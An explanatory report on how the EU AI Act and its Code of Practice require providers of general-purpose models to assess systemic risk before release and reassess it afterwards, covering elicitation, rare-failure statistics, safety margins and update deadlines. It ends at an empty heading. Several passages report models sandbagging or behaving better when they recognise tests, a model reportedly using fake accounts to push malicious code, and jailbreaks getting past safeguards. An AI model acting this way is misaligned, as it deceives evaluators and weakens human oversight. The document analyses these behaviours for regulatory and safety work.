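# Continuous risk assessment and verification of general-purpose AI models after release under the EU Code of Practice

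## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the assessment made before release

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in the EU must work out what large-scale harm the models could cause and keep that risk down. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that accompanies the Act, sets out in detail how a company can do this. A company that signs the Code commits to assessing a model before release and to reassessing it until it leaves the market. Later assessments build on the first, in which the company decides how it will measure each danger and how much risk it will accept.

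EU policymakers at first meant to regulate only applications of AI. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, traces their decision to cover models as well to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT is an application and is legally distinct from the model underneath it, on which other companies can build their own applications. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. National authorities police most applications, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, has authority over models. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider", and the rules apply equally to American, Chinese and European providers.

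### Which models carry systemic risk

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have much heavier duties. In the Act, systemic risk means a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely, seriously damaging public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

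Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has such "high-impact capabilities", judged by technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and the size or quality of the training data.

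The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), and in practice this threshold decides most cases. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that amount.

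A provider can estimate the total number of operations before anyone has tested the model, but this total measures what went into the model and gives only a rough indication of what it can do. To allow for errors, the Act lets a provider whose model exceeds the threshold try to show that it poses no systemic risk, an option that Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that is below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it a poor guide.

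### Article 55 and its timetable

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. It must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
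3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate risk continues after release because its wording includes the "use" of a model. The article does not specify how often a provider must test again or how much risk is too much. Those details come from codes of practice and, eventually, from a harmonised European standard, which providers will be able to rely on once the EU has published it. A provider that follows neither has to satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means".

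These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still prefers as a first resort. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

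Under the transitional rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 get no grace period.

### The Code and the companies that signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55, which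 apply only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. It contains all of the Code's rules on assessing that risk, both before and after release. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote the chapter, which sets out ten commitments in forty pages.

A company can sign the whole Code or a single chapter. According to the European Commission's list, the signatures in September 2026 were as follows.

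| What the company signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others |

Kroet (2025) reported some 26 signatories in August 2025, slightly more than the list has now. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because most of the 21 full signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, and the safety chapter would apply to them only if they built one, which they may never do. The participation of frontier companies matters more. The European Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories, and Bertuzzi names Meta as the notable exception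 among leading Western laboratories. The big Chinese developers are also absent, which is a further gap to the extent that their models are on the EU market and pass the threshold. Article 55 binds a provider whether or not it signs, but one that does not sign gives up the Code's ready-made way of showing that it complies.

### The four steps of the full assessment

A signatory starts by writing a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. The Framework contains the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and its estimate of when its models will reach a level that none has reached yet. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

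The company then carries out the full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it reduces them and repeats the assessment. One such risk is cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks by lowering the skill an attacker needs or adding to the damage a skilled attacker can do.

To identify systemic risks, the provider draws up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determines which are systemic for the model. The list must always include four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A provider therefore cannot leave out cyber offence because it built the model for office work. It must also write scenarios for each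 risk. For example, a small criminal gang with little technical skill might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write code that exploits it, then repeat the attack on hundreds of hospitals.

Discrimination and privacy are not on the fixed list, so a provider that does not judge them systemic for its model need not take them further. Enforcement priorities are still disputed, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Bertuzzi quotes, wants the Commission to avoid spending its effort only on cyber-attacks and loss of control. The fixed list makes that somewhat harder, because the AI Office has something definite to look for on the four named risks and much less on the others.

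Analysis takes up most of the effort. The provider gathers background information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It then tests the model. For cyber offence, testers might give the model a copy of a company network and see how far it can break in. Testers must also probe the model in an open-ended way, in case it can do things that nobody thought to test for. The results must be accurate in the test setting (internal validity), a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and repeatable by other researchers (reproducibility).

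The Code's most demanding requirements concern elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task when a tester types in a single question may pass with better tools, more computing time and some extra training. Testers therefore have to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. In the hospital case, they have to give the model the tools a real gang would and work with it as patiently. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for this work for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators normally have to run their own tests too.

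The provider uses the scenarios and test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has a lot of freedom in how it expresses this estimate, which can be a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros or a single word such as "moderate". This freedom is understandable because nobody has a good method for quantifying the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened. However, the estimate may be much less precise than the tests it is based on.

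The provider then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers it has defined in its Framework. A tier is a level of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. For cyber offence, a provider might set a lower tier at "helps an untrained person carry out known attacks" and a higher one at "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without expert help". A model that reaches a tier can still be released if the risk is acceptable with the safeguards the provider specified in advance for that tier.

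The provider must also leave a safety margin to allow for model abilities that the tests missed, safeguards that attackers get around, and improvements in the model after the assessment. If the model fell just short of the higher cyber tier in testing, the provider cannot simply treat it as safely below that tier.

The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each provider defines its own risk tiers, chooses the safeguards for them and explains to the AI Office why the result is good enough. Two companies with equally capable models could, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions. The drafters had some reason to leave this open, because the science is unsettled and a fixed threshold might soon have been wrong. But as a result, nearly everything else depends on the provider's written justification.

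If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon will be, the provider has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the identification, analysis and judgement of the risk. Against cyber offence, it could train the model to refuse requests for working attack code, filter inputs and outputs, or give only vetted users access at first. It also has to protect the model from theft, because a thief with a copy can run it without the filters. This protection has to work against at least insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

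The Code lets a provider skip the outside evaluation for a new model that it can treat as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing "safe reference model". The provider may do this if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, and if it foresees no materially different scenario and no other reason for concern. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

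The results go into a Model Report for that model, which the provider gives the AI Office by the time of release. A provider acting in good faith may submit an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the report. The report contains the justification for treating the risks as acceptable, all the relevant test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores for itself. The provider must update the report if the justification later weakens, so before release it must write down the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

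## Why an assessment made before release goes out of date

The justification in a Model Report can fail in two ways. The provider may have judged the risk correctly at release, but something changed afterwards, such as a user connecting the model to better tools or an attacker finding a way around the safeguards. Or the provider may have misjudged the risk at release because its tests were too weak or too few to reveal it. A provider that retests whenever its model changes has a fair chance of catching a new risk, but much less chance of catching an earlier mistake, which can cause harm without any change to prompt a retest.

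### Gains in capability after release

People can make a model more capable without changing its parameters. They can give it a web browser, let it work longer on each problem, or write scaffolding, which is software around the model that breaks a job into steps, stores notes and feeds results back in. They can also change the parameters by training the model a little further, which costs far less than the original training.

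*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to reach the same performance without the enhancement. This ratio is called the "compute-equivalent gain". One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was at least 20. Toolformer's extra training had taken about 0.1% of the computing power used in its original training.

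Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. An enhancement also tends to help with one kind of task, whereas a bigger training run helps with nearly everything. The models in the survey are now very old, and developers today train their models to use tools before release, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

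In 2025, a model's hacking ability could still be improved considerably after release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with an open model, no outside help and eight hours on a single high-end AI chip. The attacker could let the model retry failed tasks, give it more steps per attempt, have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure, train it on its own successful solutions, or have it redesign its own scaffolding. The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline on a set of "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The result shows that an improvement can take little computing power, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model became, because the final test set had only 36 puzzles, all from a competition for high school students.

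Wei and colleagues also explain why this works well for hacking. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so the model can learn from its own attempts, and the money at stake can justify many attempts. Repeated attempts work best on a target that the attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer. A live login page that locks after a few wrong guesses is much harder to attack this way.

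Further training alone can also make a model more capable. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that further training raised the first-attempt success rate of an open model with 14 billion parameters from 2.0% to 7.7% on puzzles from New York University's hacking competition.

Improvements can also come from other companies' models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. All 72 runs beat the model's unaided score. The average gain was 0.275, and the best scaffolding raised the score from about 0.49 to 0.91. A model already on the market may therefore become more capable because a competitor releases a better one, even if its own provider does nothing.

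The gains shrank when the model receiving the help was already strong, and other work suggests that elaborate scaffolding may add almost nothing for the best models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate scaffolds with a very simple one, in which the model works through a single long session with a few basic tools. With the same model, hardware and time limit, none of the elaborate scaffolds did significantly better than the simple one on machine-learning competition tasks. By far the largest effect came from letting a model read files and run commands instead of only writing text. If this holds for dangerous tasks, a provider can find most of what scaffolding would bring out by testing a strong model with ordinary tools, but would miss much of it by testing only in a chat window.

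Small changes sometimes help even strong models in ways that are hard to predict. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a minor change to the instructions of an agent built on GPT-5.6-sol. The change raised average scores in all four set-ups of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes, but had small and mixed effects on command-line tasks.

Computing power at run time is easier to study, because testers can give a model more of it and observe the effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this on a large scale. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when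 they ran short of memory.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
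| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains of nearly 12 points are averages with a spread almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains were small in software engineering because testers already use large budgets there, whereas on medical questions even a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

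AISI's data on hacking are more worrying. All ten models it tested on capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so nobody knows how well they would have done with more. Extra spending may also favour attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised success on an offensive hacking test but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one, where agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the crucial clue. That comparison covers only one test of each kind.

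McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of a large test budget, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. A provider that keeps the same test budget each year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

### New uses and weaker safeguards

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable if people start using it for something new. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. A provider that expected its model to be used as a chat assistant would have written scenarios in which a person has to carry out the model's advice. Once the model controls the equipment, that person's lack of skill is no longer a safeguard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) accordingly lists a material change in a model's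 use and a change in its capabilities as separate grounds for updating a Model Report.

Safeguards can also become less effective after release. Before release, testers can try only the attacks they know or can invent in the time they have. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules, had increased roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But if someone publishes a jailbreak, people with no particular skill can use it without repeating that work, and an assessment that relied on refusals or filters to stop them is no longer correct.

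The provider can block a new attack after release, so the risk can fall as well as rise. But if anyone can download the model's parameters, the provider cannot add that protection to copies already on other people's computers.

### Tests that were wrong from the start

Some of the gains described above come from mistakes in the original tests. An assessment that was right at release can become wrong when better scaffolding appears, but if the scaffolding already existed and the testers did not use it, they missed an ability the model already had. Wei and colleagues looked at seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability, including OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American institutes' for o1. In six of them, the testers let the models make several attempts, take more steps, or both. They did not let a model refine its own instructions, train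 on its own successes or revise its own scaffolding in any of the seven, although an attacker could have used all three methods.

Testing rules that seem minor can also change a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised the score by 9.3 points when the models got no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. A provider that allows only one answer per question therefore learns little about what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly and seeing which attempts work.

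Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases (also reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in the news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

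The 96% figure does not show how often the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring this. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, investigators used tools that inspect a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

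According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. Either cause would produce the same clean results before release. The difference would show up only in situations that the model takes to be real.

Some evidence is reassuring. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report which found that models could deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to, but had not been seen attempting it spontaneously. However, that summary dates from January 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.2 and the other models in the audit that cheema discusses.

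### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Even well-designed tests can miss very rare failures, including when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Suppose testers run n independent tests and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

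After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day across 100 million daily conversations. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would require about 300 million tests without a failure.

By the same arithmetic, testers can easily miss a specific behaviour. One that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 100 times a day in use, but 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of showing it even once. Searches large enough to find such behaviour do take place, but mostly after something has gone wrong. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found four cases of the kind it was looking for.

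The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testers often break the first assumption by generating thousands of prompts from a few templates. Ten thousand prompts from 100 templates may provide little more information than 100 prompts, and 100 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%.

A mismatch between tests and real use is a more serious problem, because more tests of the same kind do not fix it. If 1% of real conversations were long sessions in which the model operates a computer, and it failed in 5% of those sessions, it would fail 50,000 times a day, well above the supposed maximum of 30,000. If the tests included no such sessions, the testers could run another ten million of them without seeing a failure. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for a request that works and then repeat it. Tests full of hostile prompts,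 on the other hand, may greatly overstate how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure.

A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use because it recognises the tests. As a deliberately pessimistic example, suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of 10,000 tests but almost never in real use. Only the other 400 tests would then be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or 750,000 failures a day. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this.

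Testers can do better than counting failures by estimating each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* because a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe to a tester who tries it once.

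Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, so the forecast uses only the ten with the highest probabilities. Each probability p is converted to a score, −log(−log p). In theory, and mostly in practice, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending this line gives an estimate of how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

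Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across a wider range of test sizes. Underestimating the risk gives the provider false confidence, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

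A factor of ten is still a wide error for a decision about release, because the true rate could be one in 10,000 when the forecast is one in 100,000. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while real models handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues always drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when users find new applications or attackers adapt to the model. Their method therefore helps when there are too few tests, but not when the tests don't resemble real use. They suggest applying it to queries from real use after release, where the mismatch should be smaller.

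### What a safety margin can absorb

A provider that knows its assessment may be wrong could allow for error before release, and perhaps avoid much of the later work. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues suggested doing this with a "safety buffer", in which safeguards take effect while a model's capabilities are still some way below the dangerous level. In principle, the safety margin that Measure 4.1 of the Code requires covers most of the problems described above.

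A margin has the advantage of working before anyone gets hurt, and it does not require the provider to look at users' conversations. For a model that anyone can download, a margin may be the main protection available, because the provider cannot take the model back if it later turns out to be dangerous.

A margin works best against gradual gains that the provider can measure. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks with an ordinary token budget and 48% with ten times as much, and the provider's higher risk tier begins at 60%. The provider can extrapolate to the largest token budget an attacker could plausibly afford, add an allowance for better scaffolding, and check that the total stays below 60%. If it does, the provider has good reason to think the model will stay below the tier for some time.

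It is difficult to decide how large a margin to add. In the AISI experiments, five points would have been far more than necessary for software engineering but less than half of what was needed for mathematics and expert knowledge. A provider that based its margin on older models might set it too low, since newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. The gains from scaffolding also vary, and research has found large gains for weaker models and sometimes none for strong ones.

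Some errors cannot be estimated by extending a trend. A provider that does not know how its model's behaviour changes when the model recognises a test has no basis for estimating the resulting error. Adding a few points to the score on a hacking test also does not account for a use that the provider never thought of.

If the provider chose a very large margin, it would have to withhold or restrict many models that are in fact safe, and their users would lose the benefits. The provider also has a commercial reason to choose a small margin, and under the Code, the margin need only be "appropriate".

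Samwald and colleagues give providers one way to check the size of the margin. They include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that the margin must take into account. A provider can measure that accuracy only by comparing its predictions for models it has already released with what happened. If it allowed for a gain of five points and the model gained twelve in its first year, the provider needs a larger margin for its next model and also has to reassess the model already in use.

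## Reassessment after release: trigger points, material changes and six-month updates

A company that signs the Code agrees to assess its model "continuously" until the model leaves the market. It can't repeat the full assessment every day, because the testing alone takes weeks. "Continuously" therefore means that the company runs smaller checks throughout the model's life and repeats the full assessment when the results or certain dates require it. It runs some checks on a schedule and others after events such as the addition of a new tool or the discovery of an attack that defeats the safeguards.

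### How the checks lead to a new assessment

Measure 1.2 of the Code sets out a cycle in which the provider runs lighter-touch evaluations, monitors the model in use and collects information about serious incidents. Depending on what it learns, it examines a risk more broadly or in more depth, or repeats the full assessment. It also adjusts its safeguards to match.

A lighter-touch evaluation is a quick test, often automated, that need not meet the Code's standards for a full assessment. The provider can run it without outside evaluators or a long effort to draw out the model's full capabilities. It runs these tests at "trigger points", which are conditions set in advance. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by elapsed time, training compute, development stage, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or its "affordances", meaning the tools and systems it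 can reach.

The provider chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its Framework. For example, it might rerun a set of hacking tasks every month, each time it doubles the number of tokens the model may use, and before it opens a restricted model to the public. The Code specifies no such figures, so two providers can follow very different schedules and both comply, as long as each can defend its choice to the AI Office.

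A quick test can easily miss a dangerous ability, so finding none is only weak evidence of safety. Quick tests are more useful for detecting change. If the provider runs the same tasks in the same way each month, a jump in the score shows that something has changed, even if neither month's score reflects the model's full ability.

This works only if the test set is fairly large. Suppose a model solves 40% of 100 tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, so the score has to rise by about 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 1,000 tasks, a rise of a little over 4 points is enough. Using the same tasks in both runs usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a short automated test will still miss small gains.

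The provider has some discretion over how to respond to a warning sign, and can, for example, rerun one test with better tools or write new scenarios for one risk. But it must repeat the full assessment whenever the main conditions in Measure 7.6 for updating a Model Report are met. Even then, it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If a model gains a web browser, the provider would have to redo its hacking tests but could perhaps keep the results of a test that measured what the model knows about chemistry from memory.

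### When a Model Report needs updating

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for treating the risks as acceptable. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in the report, under which its justification would no longer hold, has come about.
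2. The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, extra tools or more computing power at run time.
3. People's use of the model, or its integration into other products, has changed or will change materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have greatly improved or the original tests have turned out to be a poor guide to real use.

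An incident involving a competitor's model can oblige a provider to reassess its own model if the provider has reason to think the two are alike. The provider must also reassess if it learns that its original tests were wrong, even if the model and its users have not changed.

The five grounds listed do not include weakened safeguards, which is odd because the Code includes them among the reasons for reviewing a Framework. The omission probably matters little, because the grounds are only examples. Also, a provider that justified releasing its model by relying on a filter can hardly keep that justification once the filter has failed.

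If a provider deliberately changes its model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish both the new full assessment and the update before it puts the changed model on the market. In all other cases, such as when someone else discovers a jailbreak, it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. The stricter rule is easy to justify because the provider controls when it releases its own changes.

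The provider must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. The extension of up to 15 business days for a provider that submits an interim report also applies here, but only to handing over the report. A provider cannot use it to launch a changed model before testing it.

For models "amongst" a provider's most capable on the market, there is also a fixed interval. The provider must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. It does not have to do so if:

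- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- it will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models omits the word "materially", so a provider that has made even small changes since its last report cannot use it. But the exception depends only on whether the model has changed. If the number of users grows tenfold or attackers find a way around the filters, the model may still be unchanged, and only the event-driven rule would require the provider to reassess.

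The exception for an upcoming release saves the provider from reassessing a model that will soon no longer be among its most capable. However, the older model usually stays on sale, and may have far more users than its successor for some time. The Code also has no rule for a delayed launch. A company that released a stronger model every five months might never reach a six-month deadline, since each model would probably stop being among its most capable before then. Its older models would then be reassessed only if the company noticed that something had changed.

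### Reviewing the Framework and acting on unacceptable risk

Measure 1.3 requires a company to review its Framework every 12 months after the model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the company's adherence to it. Such grounds include a major change in how the company develops models, incidents that suggest an unacceptable risk, and safeguards that have become much less effective.

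In the review, the company examines whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also records each time it has failed to follow the Framework since the last review, and why. If this could happen again, it makes a plan to address it. If the Framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approval.

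No matching rule requires a company to hand over the review itself. A company that discovers it broke its own Framework may therefore not have to tell the AI Office unprompted, although it must keep records of its key decisions and provide them on request.

If a reassessment finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires the same response as before release, except that the provider may also have to withdraw or recall a model that people are already using. A milder restriction might be a stricter licence or a limit on what customers may do with the model.

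These measures are strong as written, but the provider decides whether they are necessary, using its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code sets no deadline for acting on that decision and does not require a provider to suspend a model merely because its Model Report is out of date. A recall also cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### A dated example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases Heron, its first model with systemic risk, on 1 February 2027. Heron can write code, and the company relies partly on filters to stop people using it for cyber-attacks. On 1 May, the company adds a tool that lets Heron run commands on remote servers. On 10 June, researchers show the company a short prompt that gets past the filters on almost every attempt. Nobody is known to have used the prompt to cause harm.

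| Date | What the company must do | Is the deadline fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January 2027 | Approve its Framework | Yes, two weeks before release |
| By 1 February | Finish the full assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report | Yes, though the complete report can follow by 22 February if the conditions for an interim report are met |
| Before 1 May | Repeat the full assessment and update the report, if the new tool materially undermines the justification | Yes, because the company's own launch date sets it |
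| From 10 June | Reassess the risk, and restrict Heron or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable | No |
| After each approved update | Give the AI Office the updated report | Yes, five business days |
| Six months after the last report | Provide another update, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| By 1 February 2028 | Review the Framework | Yes, but the June failure may require an earlier review, which has no fixed date |

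The company would struggle to argue that the new tool is immaterial, because access to remote servers removes much of the work a human attacker would otherwise have to do when using a model that can already write attack code. The company therefore has to plan the new assessment well before May. If it approves the updated report on 20 April, the AI Office must have access by 27 April, and the next six-month update is due on 27 October.

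If the company decided that the tool was immaterial, it could launch it without a new full assessment, and the six-month deadline would remain 1 August. The company could not claim that Heron was unchanged, because the tool would have changed the model's affordances, so it would have to provide a full update unless another exception applied.

The deadline for an update after the June filter failure is harder to determine. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model tests, and that minimum would end on 8 July. The company could therefore easily defend finishing the update in the second half of July, but would find it very hard to defend finishing in December. The company and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about dates in between.

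Heron can stay on the market during this period unless the company judges the risk unacceptable or can foresee that it soon will. In a case this serious, the company would probably have to act at once, for example by switching off the server tool or limiting it to vetted customers. The separate and much shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents would apply if the company learned that someone had used the prompt to cause one of the harms they cover.

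### What counts as a material change

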